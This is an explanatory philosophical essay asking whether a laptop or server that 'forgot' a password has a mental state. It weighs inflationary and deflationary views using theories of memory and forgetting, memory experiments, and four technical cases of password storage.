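# Does a computer that "forgot" a password have a mental state? Inflationary and deflationary answers

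## What is in dispute when someone says a computer forgot a password?

English speakers say that computers remember, know, want and forget, usually without asking whether they mean it. Philosophers of mind and language disagree about these attributions of mental states, and their positions fall roughly into two groups. On an inflationary position, people mean at least some of the attributions literally, and the attributions can be true. On a deflationary position, the attributions either don't credit the computer with a genuine mental state or are false.

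A forgotten password is a good example because we say that both people and computers forget passwords. Suppose Ruth cannot log in to her email and says, "I've forgotten my password." The next week, her laptop, which has always filled in the password for her, leaves the box empty, and she says, "My laptop's forgotten my password."

The first sentence implies that Ruth once knew the password and has lost it, at least for now. The second implies that the laptop used to supply the password and no longer does. Two people who agree about every byte on the disk can still disagree about whether the second sentence also implies that the laptop once knew something, so a better description of the hardware will not settle the matter by itself.

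### Aboutness and content

Before Ruth forgot her password, she had a memory that was about it. Philosophers call this feature intentionality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* describes as the power of minds and mental states to be about, represent or stand for things. The entry lists remembering as a mental state, along with believing and desiring. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) point out in *Intentionality* that an iceberg is not about anything, though a belief can be about icebergs.

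A state's content is what it represents. *Syntax, Semantics, and Intentionality*, a chapter from a textbook on artificial intelligence, gives the example of Jane, who wants to buy green leg-warmers today, and Tom, who also wants Jane to buy them today. They have separate thoughts with the same content. In Ruth's case the content was something like "the password for my email is tulip47". This is more than the string of characters, because reciting "tulip47" doesn't help her get into her email if she has no idea what it opens. Unlike a bare string, the content can also be wrong, for instance if her husband changed the password last night.

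Aboutness is an odd relation, partly because its object need not exist. Ruth can try to remember the password to an account she never opened, but she can't sit next to a person who does not exist. It also matters how the object is described. In Dennett and Haugeland's example, if Jones is the Mad Strangler, someone who sits next to Jones sits next to the Mad Strangler, but someone who believes that Jones is harmless need not believe that the Mad Strangler is harmless. The same is true of passwords. If Ruth uses "tulip47" for both her email and the library, she may remember her library password and have forgotten her email password, though they are the same string. A laptop can likewise lose its record for the email site and keep the one for the library. This similarity is suggestive but proves little, since a paper notebook with one page torn out would have it too, and many philosophers hold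 that notebooks and computers get their aboutness only from the people who use them.

Intentionality is easily confused with doing things on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that an intention is one particular kind of mental state, with a special role in bringing about actions, whereas beliefs, hopes and hatreds all have intentionality. People rarely forget passwords on purpose either, so it is correct but irrelevant to say that the laptop did not mean to lose the password.

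Many philosophers think consciousness is also a separate matter. The encyclopedia entry *Consciousness and Intentionality* (2002) counts a state as conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when someone feels dizzy. Ruth has no experience of her password in dreamless sleep, yet nobody would say that she forgets it every night and relearns it every morning. The textbook chapter sets consciousness aside and discusses whether computers that feel nothing could still have genuine mental states. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), nearly all theories of belief have allowed a belief to exist without an accompanying felt state. Some philosophers tie aboutness to consciousness much more tightly, and the encyclopedia entry surveys several ways of doing so. But the claim that laptops don't feel anything counts against Ruth's second sentence only with the further premise that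 nothing can forget unless it can also feel, and that premise needs an argument.

### Four machines that "forgot"

Ruth's complaint about the laptop could have several causes, and a verdict that sounds right for one can sound silly for another, as four cases show.

In Case A, Ruth's son has deleted the record of her email password while tidying her browser's settings. The browser saves passwords in a small database on the disk, where each record pairs a site's address and a username with a password. When a login page loads, the browser searches the database for the address and fills in the box if it finds a match. It now finds no match for Ruth's email, so the box stays empty. Traces of the old data may remain on the disk until they are overwritten, but the browser's normal operation won't restore them.

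In case B the record is intact, but the browser cannot decrypt it. Browsers commonly encrypt stored passwords using a key, a secret number kept apart from the record. Without the key, there is no practical way to reverse the encryption. Ruth has copied her browser's files to a new laptop but left the key on the old one, so the box is as empty as in case A. If she recovers the key, the password comes back at once, without anyone typing it in again.

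Case C involves no stored password. Some weeks ago Ruth typed her password by hand, and the laptop held it only long enough to pass it to the email company's server. The server accepted it and sent back a session token, a long random string that the browser stores and returns with every later request so that the server keeps treating those requests as hers. When the token expired, the server answered the next request with a login page, and it looked to Ruth as though the laptop had forgotten her password.

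Case D moves from the laptop to the server. The email company needs to tell a right password from a wrong one, and it has good reason not to keep a list of its customers' passwords, which a thief could copy. So when Ruth first chooses her password *p*, the server generates a random string *s*, called a salt, and puts both through a one-way function *H*, which is easy to compute and for practical purposes impossible to run backwards. The server then stores *s* together with the result,

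*h* = *H*(*s*, *p*),

and discards *p*. When somebody later types a candidate *q*, the server computes *H*(*s*, *q*) and lets them in if the result equals *h*. Because each customer has a different salt, two people with the same password get different values of *h*, and a thief cannot crack the whole list with one table worked out in advance. The upshot is a machine that can check any password anyone offers it and cannot state the correct one, short of trying guesses until one fits. This is why the "Forgot your password?" link on such a site leads to a form for choosing a new password and never to the old one. Has the server forgotten Ruth's password, then? It discarded the string within moments of receiving it, and it has recognised it correctly ever since.

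### What the sentence means, and whether it is true

Two questions are easy to confuse here: what Ruth's sentence means when she says it about the laptop, and whether it is true given that meaning.

Carrie Figdor, a philosopher, gives a good model of how to separate a claim's meaning from its truth in *1. The Problem*, a blog post about her book *Pieces of Mind* (2018). Biologists now write that plants make decisions and that neurons have preferences. Figdor holds that these verbs are literal and refer to the same thing as when they apply to people. She rejects readings that treat such talk as nonsense, metaphor, or technical vocabulary. The claims may still be false, as *Pieces of Mind*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out: perhaps neurons do not predict anything, but "predict" still refers to one kind of activity, in a child or in a neuron. Figdor's separation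 of meaning from truth applies to Ruth, but her case for the literal reading does not directly apply, since she confines it to peer-reviewed science and excludes popular writing.

So does the technical reading, which is more tempting for computers than for neurons. Many phones and laptops have a command labelled "Forget This Network", which deletes the saved details of a Wi-Fi connection. Perhaps "forget" now has a second sense in computing, "delete", much as "memory" has become a word for a kind of chip. If Ruth is using that sense, her sentence is true in case A but implies nothing about minds. Figdor calls such uses "literal but not Literal", meaning that the speaker means exactly what she says, but the word refers to something different from what it refers to in people. To matter for the dispute, a literal reading has to give "forgot" the same meaning for the laptop as for Ruth.

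If "forgot" means the same thing for a computer as for a person, the sentence may be literally true. That is a bold claim about a web browser, though philosophers have made bolder ones about chatbots. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's "Whole Hog Thesis", on which ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent—on par with humans". More modestly, *AI Wellbeing* surveys theories that tie belief to how a system is disposed to behave, or to whether others can interpret it as having beliefs. It concludes that language agents (programs that use a language model to plan and act) have beliefs and desires according to the viable theories, and that many of these theories imply the same of simpler systems that cannot use language. A password database would test how simple such a system can be.

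Or the sentence may be literal and false, in which case Ruth means what she says and is wrong. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of this kind of mistake, an imagined person who is at first duped by ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's very simple chatbot. The position is harder to defend for passwords, because programmers who know precisely how browsers store them still say that the browser forgot. Anyone who holds it needs to explain why people who know all the facts keep asserting a falsehood.

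A third position avoids that problem by denying that the sentence is literal. The sentence is still useful, because it tells Ruth's husband that somebody will have to type the password in. It might be shorthand for a description of what the machine did or stores, a metaphor, or a pretence that everyone present understands. Dennett and Haugeland illustrate the shorthand reading with a vending machine that accepts American quarters. They say that it "makes mistakes", in scare quotes, and then explain literally that it sometimes goes into its accepting state when the object in the slot is a worthless slug. The literal version of Ruth's sentence might be that the laptop had a record of her password and no longer has it. That version can be true or false. It is true in case A and false in case C, where there never was a record. In case B, the answer depends on whether having a record that nothing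 can read still counts as having one.

All three positions tend to assume that Ruth's own forgetting is a rich mental affair, and to ask whether the laptop's measures up to it. But her forgetting may involve less than people suppose. Perhaps remembering a password, for anyone or anything, is just being in a state that yields the password when needed, and forgetting is leaving that state. The sentence would then be literal but require little of persons or machines, and in case A the laptop would have forgotten in the same sense as Ruth. Dennett leans this way. He would reject any split between genuine and faux attributions, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews remarks, and he and Haugeland recommend denying that a person's mental representations have a more original kind of aboutness than sentences and maps do. Such an account must still specify what remembering requires, and case D shows that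 the choice matters. The server has forgotten the password if remembering requires the ability to produce it, but still remembers it if the ability to tell it from other strings is enough.

### Two things to deflate, and several uses of the labels

The undemanding position makes the word "deflationary" ambiguous. Someone who holds it deflates forgetting in general, including Ruth's, and so says that the laptop really did forget. A philosopher who deflates only the talk about computers, and not human minds, says that it did not. Both might call themselves deflationists, yet they give Ruth opposite answers. It is less confusing to classify people by their verdict on the computer, which makes the literal-and-true and undemanding positions inflationary and the other two deflationary.

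Published work uses "inflationary" in both a wide and a narrow sense. Grzankowski and colleagues, who write about large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), count as inflationism any view on which at least some attributions of mentality to these models are "accurate or appropriate". One warranted attribution of a simple belief is enough. Palminteri and Pistilli (2025), in *The Cognitive Biases Behind Inflationary and Deflationary Claims about Large Language Models*, use "inflationary" for claims that language models represent a significant step towards artificial general intelligence, or even machine consciousness, and "deflationary" for claims that dismiss the models as "mere trickster artifacts". Grzankowski and colleagues note the difference, and quote the other pair's description of the inflationary stance as "easily attributing higher-order cognition" to these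 models. If we apply the wide sense to laptops, anyone who thinks that Ruth's browser truly forgot is an inflationist. In the narrow sense they are not, since nobody treats a forgotten password as a sign of general intelligence. Palminteri and Pistilli suspect that wishful thinking and other biases contribute to the extreme claims on both sides, and it would be unfair to apply that diagnosis to someone who claims only that a browser lost a piece of knowledge.

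The phrase "accurate or appropriate" is also imprecise, because an attribution can be appropriate without being accurate. A revised abstract of the same paper, *Deflating Deflationism* (listed under Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues, 2025), first describes inflationists as people who endorse the truth of such attributions. It then introduces a "practical" inflationism, on which people may attribute mental states to language models wherever doing so is practical and the benefits are weighed against risks such as emotional dependency. Someone who finds "the laptop forgot" useful but untrue would seem to be a deflationist by the first description and an inflationist by the second. Truth is the better dividing line for the password sentence, because hardly anyone denies that the sentence is useful.

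Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, use "deflationary" for another kind of claim, that language models are "just next-token predictors", programs that only compute a likely next piece of text. Ruth's son could similarly say of case A, "The laptop didn't forget anything, it's just a deleted record." Everyone in the dispute accepts that the record was deleted. The word "just" adds the claim that deleting it was not also forgetting, and Hussain and colleagues are right that claims of this form need further justification.

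## What must be true of a person who has forgotten a password?

Ruth's own forgetting is the standard for judging whether her laptop forgot, but philosophers have written surprisingly little about what forgetting is. Frise (2018), in *Forgetting*, counts only three uses of "forget" in a landmark paper on remembering, and offers a theory of forgetting.

### State, process or event

Frise uses a password as an example. "Maria is forgetting her password" could describe the state Maria is in as she stares at a login page and nothing comes to mind. It could also describe a process, in which she is gradually losing a password she hasn't typed since March. Some forgetting looks more like an event that happens at a particular time. In another of Frise's examples, someone plans to phone a friend at noon but is too busy then and forgets to call.

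When Ruth says "I've forgotten my password," she is reporting a state. It can still be true tomorrow without her having spent the night forgetting. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, however, maintains that forgetting is always a process. On his view, if a mental state guarantees that something is true, as seeing that it is raining does, then anyone in that state knows it. Forgetting that it rained guarantees that it did rain, since nobody can forget a falsehood, but it doesn't guarantee knowing that it rained. If forgetting were a mental state, it would therefore be a counterexample to his view. Frise replies with the case of someone who studied a list of astrophysics terms long ago and now can't reproduce it. The process of forgetting ended years ago, yet the person rightly feels that the list is forgotten now. Frise prefers to explain the process in terms of the state, as passing from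 a lesser degree of forgetting to a greater one.

A person can forget all or part of a password. If Ruth remembers that hers was a flower and a number but not which flower, she has forgotten only part of it, though she still can't log in. In Case A, where her son deleted the record, there is an event and a resulting state but no gradual decline between them. Most human forgetting is more gradual, but this difference doesn't seem to have much to do with minds, since a blow to the head can also remove a memory suddenly.

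### Losing a memory and failing to find it

Suppose Ruth gives up trying to remember her password, and an hour later it comes to her in the shower. Most people would say that she had forgotten it for that hour, although it was evidently still in her head. Some of the writers Frise surveys define forgetting as the loss of a mental record or of a belief. Others define it as a failure to retrieve, which fits Ruth's case better.

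Failure to retrieve can't be the whole story either. If we forget whatever we are not currently recalling, Ruth is at this moment forgetting her mother's name and nearly everything else she knows. Counting only failed attempts helps, but if Ruth tries to come up with her neighbour's password she will fail, and she has not forgotten it, because she never learned it. Frise's own theory has three conditions. A person forgets something at a given time if and only if:

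1. she has learned it by then;
2. she fails to access it internally at that time; and
3. either she intends to access it by then, or it is internally inaccessible to her.

Because of the word "internally", Ruth can have forgotten the password even with it in front of her on a sticky note in her husband's handwriting. The first half of the third condition covers a name on the tip of the tongue, and the second half covers an old locker combination that she never thinks about and has no plan to retrieve. Access failure and inaccessibility both come in degrees, so on this theory forgetting can too. The theory also implies that people can forget what they still know, which Frise welcomes. For example, a quiz contestant who knows that the fifth US president was James Monroe, but cannot produce the name for the moment, has forgotten it and still knows it.

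Psychologists had drawn the underlying distinction by experiment half a century earlier. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, call information available if its trace is still in storage, and accessible if the person can retrieve it in the circumstances. They played recorded word lists to high-school students in and around Toronto and analysed results from 929 of them. Each list had 12, 24 or 48 words, grouped into categories of one, two or four words. Students heard each category's name just before its words, such as "weapons" before "bomb, cannon", but had to remember only the words. Afterwards, half of each class got a booklet listing the category names, and the other half got numbered blank lines. Both halves had heard the same recording with the same instructions, so any difference in their scores had to come from retrieval.

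The difference was largest for the list of 48 words from 48 categories. Students given the category names recalled about 35 words and students without them about 16, a gap of 19.8 words, or 126%. Everyone then took a second test with the names supplied. The students who had first been tested without them improved significantly on every list but one, though they still recalled slightly fewer words than the others. Lucky guesses explain very little of the gap between the groups. On the list with the smallest significant gap, Tulving and Pearlstone estimate that guessing would have added about 0.16 of a word to the cued scores, and the actual gap was more than ten times that.

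So a person's failure to recall something is poor evidence that the memory is gone. Some of the words in the experiment may have decayed, since even the students with cues missed about a quarter of the longest list. If Ruth never recovers her password, nobody can say whether her brain has erased it or whether she never came across the right reminder. With a laptop, a technician can easily check the disk to see whether the record is gone, as in case A, or still there but encrypted without its key, as in case B.

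Psychologists' talk of storage and retrieval has some history with computers. Tulving and Pearlstone illustrate the idea of intact but unreachable memories with an information-processing model from Edward Feigenbaum's 1961 computing conference paper on simulating verbal learning. In the doctoral thesis *A Phenomenology of Forgetting*, Walker (2023) objects that the psychological tradition treats the brain like a hard drive. If Walker is right, we should expect a hard drive to fit psychologists' description of forgetting, and the fit gives us little reason to conclude that the laptop forgets in both of the ways that people do.

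### The trace between learning and recall

The landmark paper in which Frise found so little discussion of forgetting is C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher's "Remembering" (1966), the source of the causal theory of memory. As Sutton and Windhorst explain in *Extended and Constructive Remembering* (2009), the theory holds that a person remembers something only if she represents it now with reasonable accuracy, she experienced it at the time, and her experience produced a lasting state or series of states in her, called the memory trace, that eventually helped to produce her present representation.

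The third condition has to exclude some causal routes from past knowledge to present recital. Suppose Ruth once told her husband the password, then forgot it completely, and he now tells it back to her. She can recite it because she once knew it and told him, but she doesn't remember it. She is only repeating what he said. Martin and Deutscher discuss a similar case, in which a man called Kent loses his memory of a car accident and hears the story back from a friend. To exclude such cases, they require a trace that carries the information itself, a "structural analogue" of the thing remembered. Sutton and Windhorst explain that the trace need not be a perfect copy, but it must have at least as many features as there are details that the person can report.

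Martin and Deutscher think the memory trace need not be in the brain, and they give two examples to show that its location doesn't matter. In one, a student who can't remember his chemistry burns the formulas into his palm with a hot needle and reads them by touch in the examination. The causal chain never leaves his body, yet he remembers only what he inscribed, not what he read in the book. In the other, imaginary creatures receive factory-made metal boxes at birth. They remember as we do, without first putting questions to the box, but only while connected to it. Martin and Deutscher count this as real remembering, so their theory can't exclude a laptop for being made of metal. Nor does it imply that a laptop can remember, because the creatures in the example do the remembering, and a deflationist may reply that a laptop corresponds to the box alone.

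The theory also needs some adjustment before it applies to passwords. Philosophers developed it mainly for episodic memory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017) describes roughly as memory for the events of one's personal past. A password is a fact, and memory for facts is semantic. Ruth may know hers without recalling the afternoon when she chose it, so the theory has to replace experiencing the event with learning the fact. Some philosophers drop the causal requirement and hold that remembering is simply a way of knowing, a view that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* calls the epistemic theory. Others treat memory as a retained ability. The philosopher Christoph Hoerl doubts that this view can do without traces, because something has to distinguish a person who remembers an event from one who can describe it only because of a diary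 entry, and a trace is the obvious candidate.

Sutton and Windhorst worry instead that the theory makes memory too much like a recording. They compare remembering to collage. A witness who saw a green car in poor light may remember it as blue until a friend corrects her, and then remember it as green. The second memory is more accurate, but it has the wrong causal history. Password memory may involve construction too. Ruth might rebuild "tulip47" each time from the flowers by her old front door and the number on it, without storing the string itself. Frise's theory can accommodate this, since something may be inaccessible because it is hard to generate. If Sutton and Windhorst are right, the browser's record is much more like a recording than human memory is.

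### The four cases against the conditions

This discussion suggests four candidate conditions for having forgotten a password: the forgetter once knew the password, learning it left a trace, the trace is now gone or out of reach, and the failure belongs to a subject, someone or something that has forgotten.

| Condition | A: record deleted | B: key missing | C: session token expired | D: only *h* and the salt kept |
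|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | Had a record; knowledge disputed | Had a readable record; knowledge disputed | Held the string only while sending it | Received the string; knowledge disputed |
| Trace | Yes, until the deletion | Yes, still on the disk | None that lasted | Yes, but good only for recognition |
| Loss or inaccessibility | Loss | Inaccessibility | No stored password to lose | Recall impossible, recognition intact |
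| Subject of the failure | Laptop, if it can be a subject | Unclear which laptop | Unclear: the server refused the token | Server, if it can be a subject |

Case A looks like loss and is the closest match to a person's forgetting. Case B looks like failed retrieval, but it is harder to say what did the forgetting. Ruth's new laptop has never filled in her password, and her old one, which kept the key, may still be able to, so strictly speaking neither laptop has forgotten anything. The comparison with failed retrieval works only if the subject is the browser's collection of saved files, which moved to the new laptop without the key needed to read one of them. This problem doesn't usually arise with people, because a person's memories don't move to a new body and leave behind the ability to recall them.

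Case C fails at the start because the laptop kept no password to forget. Walker notes that forgetting something looks much like never having experienced it from the outside, since in both cases the person cannot supply the information. The laptop did hold the string for a moment, though, and psychologists disagree about whether people can forget what was only ever in working memory, the short-lived store that holds a phone number while one dials it. According to Frise, Daniel Schacter thinks they can, and the philosopher Kourken Michaelian disagrees. Even on Schacter's view, the forgetting would have happened weeks ago, seconds after Ruth typed the password, and today she noticed the token expiring.

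Case D is the hardest, because the server can recognise the password but can never recall it. People are often in a similar position. Koriat (2000) remarks that someone who cannot retrieve an acquaintance's name may still pick it out from a set of wrong ones. But that person may recall the name unaided on another day, whereas no prompt short of the whole password will ever help the server. Tulving and Pearlstone avoided recognition tests for a related reason. Such a test presents the correct item, so passing it doesn't show that the person had stored enough to reproduce the item.

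People can also recall words they fail to recognize, so each ability can be present without the other. In Tulving's *When is recall higher than recognition?*, sixteen people learned 48 word pairs until they had managed two perfect trials. When they then saw the second word of each pair on its own, they failed to identify about 10% of these words. The server's kind of recognition also retains unusually little of what was learned. Deutscher's *Memory* (2017) reports the view that we remember something, as opposed to imagining or inferring it, only to the extent that we retain a structural analogue of it. The value *h* preserves almost none of the password's structure. Changing one letter of the password produces an entirely different *h*, and nobody can read the first letter or the length from it. Ruth, even at her worst, can say that her password began with a flower. By this standard the server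 remembers very little about the password, although it is never wrong about whether a candidate matches.

### Where a mind comes in

Inflationists and deflationists agree that a computer can hold a trace of a password, lose it, or keep it but be unable to retrieve it. These conditions are physical, and a technician can check them. Prior knowledge is different, because saying that the laptop once knew the password already attributes a mental state to it. An inflationist therefore can't assume that the laptop forgot in order to prove that it once knew the password, and a deflationist who says it couldn't forget because it never knew anything still has to show that it never did.

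Whether Frise's account avoids the problem seems to depend on what he means by "learned". He allows learning with strange causes, such as tampering with the brain, and at one point loosely describes learning as "a taking in". If taking in is enough, the browser learned the password when it wrote the record, and cases A and B satisfy all three of his conditions. But he presents forgetting as a mental relation between a subject and a content, and admits to saying too little about what learning is. If learning a password means coming to know it, the laptop can have forgotten the password only if it once knew it.

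Walker would require more. In Walker's account, forgetting differs from never having had the experience because the person once attended to the thing in the right way, and what we attend to depends on what we care about. A browser cares about nothing, so it would always fail the first condition. This seems too strict for passwords and other facts. As Frise points out, not all learning is conscious, and people can forget jingles they picked up without paying attention.

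Frise's third condition also mentions a mental state, the intention to access what one has forgotten, but inaccessibility can satisfy it instead. A machine without intentions can therefore meet the condition when a failure lasts, but not when it is brief. Suppose the browser freezes once, leaves the box empty, and fills it correctly a minute later. If Ruth had a similar lapse while logging in, she would count as forgetting, because she was trying to recall the password. The browser's record was accessible all along, so the browser did not forget unless it can intend things.

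### A memory without a belief

An inflationist might try to argue that forgetting doesn't require prior knowledge. Knowing something is usually thought to involve believing it. If memory doesn't require belief, perhaps the laptop had a memory of the password without believing or knowing anything, and forgot the password by losing that memory.

Martin and Deutscher's painter, discussed in Hoerl's *Remembering Events* (2014), is a possible human example of memory without knowledge. He sets out to paint an imaginary farmyard and produces an accurate picture of one he saw once as a child. He believes he made the scene up, but Martin and Deutscher say he is remembering it. Hoerl denies that the painter remembers the event. He argues that the painter has kept, and consciously uses, knowledge of what certain things look like, and takes the scene for fiction because he does not remember seeing it.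 If Hoerl is right, the painter is a poor model for a memory that involves no knowledge.

In a second example, from the Brains Blog post *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, Kenneth Aizawa imagines a man called Dotto. The right names always come to Dotto when he sees people's faces, but he distrusts his memory and never relies on the names. Daniel Weiskopf replies in the comments that Dotto remembers the names but doesn't believe them. A memory, he suggests, is just "an accessible informational trace of a certain sort", and it becomes a belief when the person endorses it. Aizawa makes a similar point with Dan and Doubting Dan, who get identical scores on a test of nonsense syllables, though Doubting Dan is convinced that all his answers are wrong. It would be strange to say that only Dan has a memory.

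Weiskopf's definition seems to fit a password database almost perfectly, except for the words "of a certain sort", and the whole dispute could be restated as a dispute about those words. Dotto and Doubting Dan are also people who could endorse what comes to mind but happen not to, so their cases don't show that something incapable of endorsing anything can have memories.

Suppose "tulip47" does come into Ruth's head at the login page, but she dismisses it as the password for some old account. She has the trace, and has even retrieved it, but she will still say, correctly, that she has forgotten her email password. She has lost the pairing of the string with her email. The browser's record does contain that pairing. Whether using it to fill in the right box amounts to taking "tulip47" to be the password depends on how much of a mental state is a matter of its functional role, meaning what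 it does in the system.

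## Can the sentence be replaced by a description of the mechanism?

Suppose Ruth complains that her laptop has forgotten her password. A technician can check the browser's database and tell her that someone has deleted the saved record. She might well answer that this is all she meant. On the shorthand reading she is right, because "the laptop forgot" only abbreviates a report like the technician's. Defenders of this reading can argue from paraphrase, from the absence of the usual consequences of forgetting, or from the proper use of words. Only the first argument is specifically about shorthand, since any deflationist could use the other two.

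### Saying the same thing without "forgot"

For case A, the paraphrase argument has three premises:

1. "Someone has deleted the saved record of my password" conveys everything that "My laptop has forgotten my password" conveys.
2. The sentence about the record attributes no mental state to the laptop.
3. If we can replace a sentence without loss by one that attributes no mental state, the original doesn't attribute one either.

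It follows that Ruth's complaint attributes no mental state to her laptop.

The computer scientist John McCarthy gives a reason to doubt premise 1. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), he denies that "The dog wants to go out" is short for a report of the dog's behaviour, since people can tell in many ways that a dog wants to go out. He also denies that it is short for a specific prediction of what the dog will do next. It can't be short for a statement about the dog's nervous system either, because we don't know enough about dog physiology. McCarthy thinks the sentence is useful because it is connected with all of these things, and because it corresponds in an informative way to similar sentences about people.

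He adds that we can make similar statements about machines, and most of what he says applies to the laptop. Ruth might discover the problem from an empty box, or because the browser offers to save a password she thought it already had. Her complaint doesn't let us predict anything very specific either, since her son may restore the record from a backup before she next logs in. The point about physiology is weaker here, because the people who wrote the browser know exactly how it stores passwords, while nobody can describe a dog's wish in terms of neurons.

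McCarthy imagines a fancy thermostat that adapts to each member of a family and comes with a long technical appendix in small print. Someone who has never read the appendix may sit in an uncomfortable room and suspect that "It has forgotten what climate I like." It would be odd if this person were abbreviating a description they could not give. A philosopher who regards such sentences as shorthand for the mechanism can reply that people often leave the details to experts, as a driver does when telling a garage that the clutch has gone.

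But it is unclear which details Ruth is leaving to the experts. "Someone has deleted the saved record" is true in case A and false in case B, where the record is intact and the key is missing. If her sentence abbreviates a different description in each case, then Ruth, who sees only an empty box, doesn't know which of the two things she has just said. A list of alternatives (someone deleted the record, or the key is missing, or the disk has failed) could be extended indefinitely. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett makes a related point in favour of mental explanations in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), which is that they can group together pieces of behaviour that a chemical explanation would not.

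The defender could fall back on a more general description, such as "The browser can no longer supply the password it used to supply." This covers A and B, and it rightly excludes case C, where Ruth had typed the password by hand, but it is too broad. Suppose the email company redesigns its login page and the browser can no longer find the password box. The browser has stopped supplying the password, but Ruth can still read it in the browser's list of saved passwords, and nobody who knew this would say the browser had forgotten it. A better version is "The browser used to have the password in a form it could use, and no longer does."

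That paraphrase seems about right, but it no longer describes the mechanism, because it doesn't mention the disk, the database or the encryption. With "Ruth" in place of "the browser", it could be true of Ruth. It is also close to how someone with an undemanding view of forgetting would define forgetting, for anyone or anything. So the more cases the paraphrase covers, the harder it is to be sure that premise 2 is true of it.

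Premise 3 has its own problem. If neuroscientists could one day say which connections in Ruth's brain had weakened when she forgot her password, a report of those connections might replace "Ruth forgot" as well as the report of the deletion replaces "the laptop forgot". Few people would conclude that Ruth never had a mental state. A deflationist will say that the neural report leaves something out, perhaps what it is like to struggle to remember a password, while the technician's report about the laptop leaves out nothing. That may be true, but it assumes that the laptop had no mental state to leave out, which is what the argument was meant to show.

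### If the two sentences do mean the same

Philosophers have long used paraphrase to avoid saying that certain things exist. Van Inwagen (2014), in *Alston on ontological commitment*, gives the example of someone who doesn't want to admit that there are holes, and so says that a cheese is triply perforate instead of saying that there are three holes in it. William Alston (1958), in *Ontological Commitments*, argues that this cannot work. He considers the sentence "There is a possibility that James will come" and its proposed replacement, "The statement that James will come is not certainly false." If people use the two sentences to make the same assertion, then anyone who utters the second has also asserted that there is a possibility. If they don't, then nobody has shown that we can say what we wanted to say without asserting that there are possibilities.

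Alston holds that what we admit exists depends on the statement we make, not on the sentence we use to make it. Telling a man who is afraid of policemen that "Policemanship is exemplified around the corner" won't make him feel any better, because it makes the same statement as "There is a policeman around the corner".

Alston writes about sentences that begin "There is", and Ruth's sentence, "My laptop has forgotten my password", doesn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Commitment*, the philosopher W. V. Quine held that ordinary subject-predicate sentences carry no commitment to properties, so Ruth's needn't commit her to an extra item called a forgetting. The dispute is over whether "has forgotten my password" is true of the laptop. But Alston's dilemma doesn't depend on this grammatical difference. If the report of the deletion makes the same statement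 as "it forgot", then the technician who reports the deletion has also said that the laptop forgot.

A deflationist who relies on the equivalence concludes that the mental sentence really just describes the mechanism. An inflationist can accept the same equivalence and conclude that, for a browser, deleting the record is forgetting. We can't tell from the paraphrase alone which of them is right, so the deflationist needs another reason to treat the mechanical sentence as the more revealing one.

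Alston thinks a scientist would not stop believing in electrons merely because someone had translated every sentence about them into a synonymous sentence of another form. A rival theory would convince the scientist if it did the same jobs and had no sentences synonymous with "There are electrons". A deflationist could drop the claim that "The browser forgot the password" means the same as a description of its database, and argue instead that the description does everything we need "forgot" for, and does it better. That is quite plausible for the browser's programmers. But it would show that they can stop saying that browsers forget, not what people mean when they say it. It also wouldn't show that the sentence is false, because plenty of true sentences are dispensable.

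According to Alston, paraphrase is useful for curing confusions. "There is a possibility that James will come" looks like "There is a fruit that James will eat", so people are tempted to ask what possibilities are made of. Similarly, "My laptop has forgotten my password" looks like "My husband has forgotten my password", and a child might ask whether the laptop is sorry. The child has no reason to keep asking after seeing that Ruth could have made the same complaint by mentioning a deleted record. Alston allows that the reverse translation might sometimes help too, since any wording can cause confusion. If Ruth hears in case B that a key is missing, she may start looking in drawers, so it would be kinder to tell her that the browser can't remember the password at the moment.

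The technician's description is also less purely mechanical than it sounds. Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, argues that a device is a digital computer only because people have assigned 0 and 1 to its electronic states, such as low and high voltages. They could have assigned them the other way round. He compares this to money, since whether a piece of paper is currency is an objective matter but depends on what a central bank once did. "Record" and "password" seem to be words of this kind. This is compatible with the shorthand reading, because an assignment made by engineers isn't a mental state of the laptop. Still, a paraphrase of Ruth's sentence in the language of physics would be enormously long and different for every model of disk.

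### The missing consequences

The second argument starts from what we expect when a person forgets something. When Ruth forgets her password, her husband can remind her. She may feel embarrassed, and he may blame her if she has locked them both out of a shared account. She also keeps many related beliefs, such as that she has an email account, that passwords keep strangers out of it, and that hers had a flower in it. None of this seems to be true of the laptop. According to the argument, a speaker can't be using a word in its usual sense if all its usual consequences are missing, so Ruth must mean much less by "forgot" when she applies it to a machine.

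These consequences don't all matter equally. Something very like reminding is possible in case B, since the password comes back as soon as the browser has its key, whereas in case A Ruth has to enter the password again. Many clear cases of forgetting involve no embarrassment or blame. A two-year-old who forgets where he left his shoe feels no shame and is too young to blame. The related beliefs matter more than reminding, embarrassment or blame.

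This part of the argument relies on holism about belief, a view philosophers associate above all with Donald Davidson. A holist thinks that nothing can have just one belief, because a state counts as a belief with a particular content only through its connections with other beliefs. In an example from Big Think, a surgeon tries to wire the belief "I have an older brother living in Cleveland" into someone's brain. If the patient says this aloud, remembers that he is an only child, and wonders what made him say it, the surgeon has not installed a belief, since the idea vanished as soon as the patient reflected. If the patient instead keeps insisting both that he is an only child and that he has an older brother in Cleveland, he seems to be repeating a sentence like a parrot.

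The browser's record looks rather like the surgeon's handiwork. It pairs a site's address with a username and a string, and little else comes with it. If the email company goes bankrupt, Ruth will conclude that her password is useless, but the browser will keep the record for years and may fill in the password on a page put up by a thief who has since bought the company's web address.

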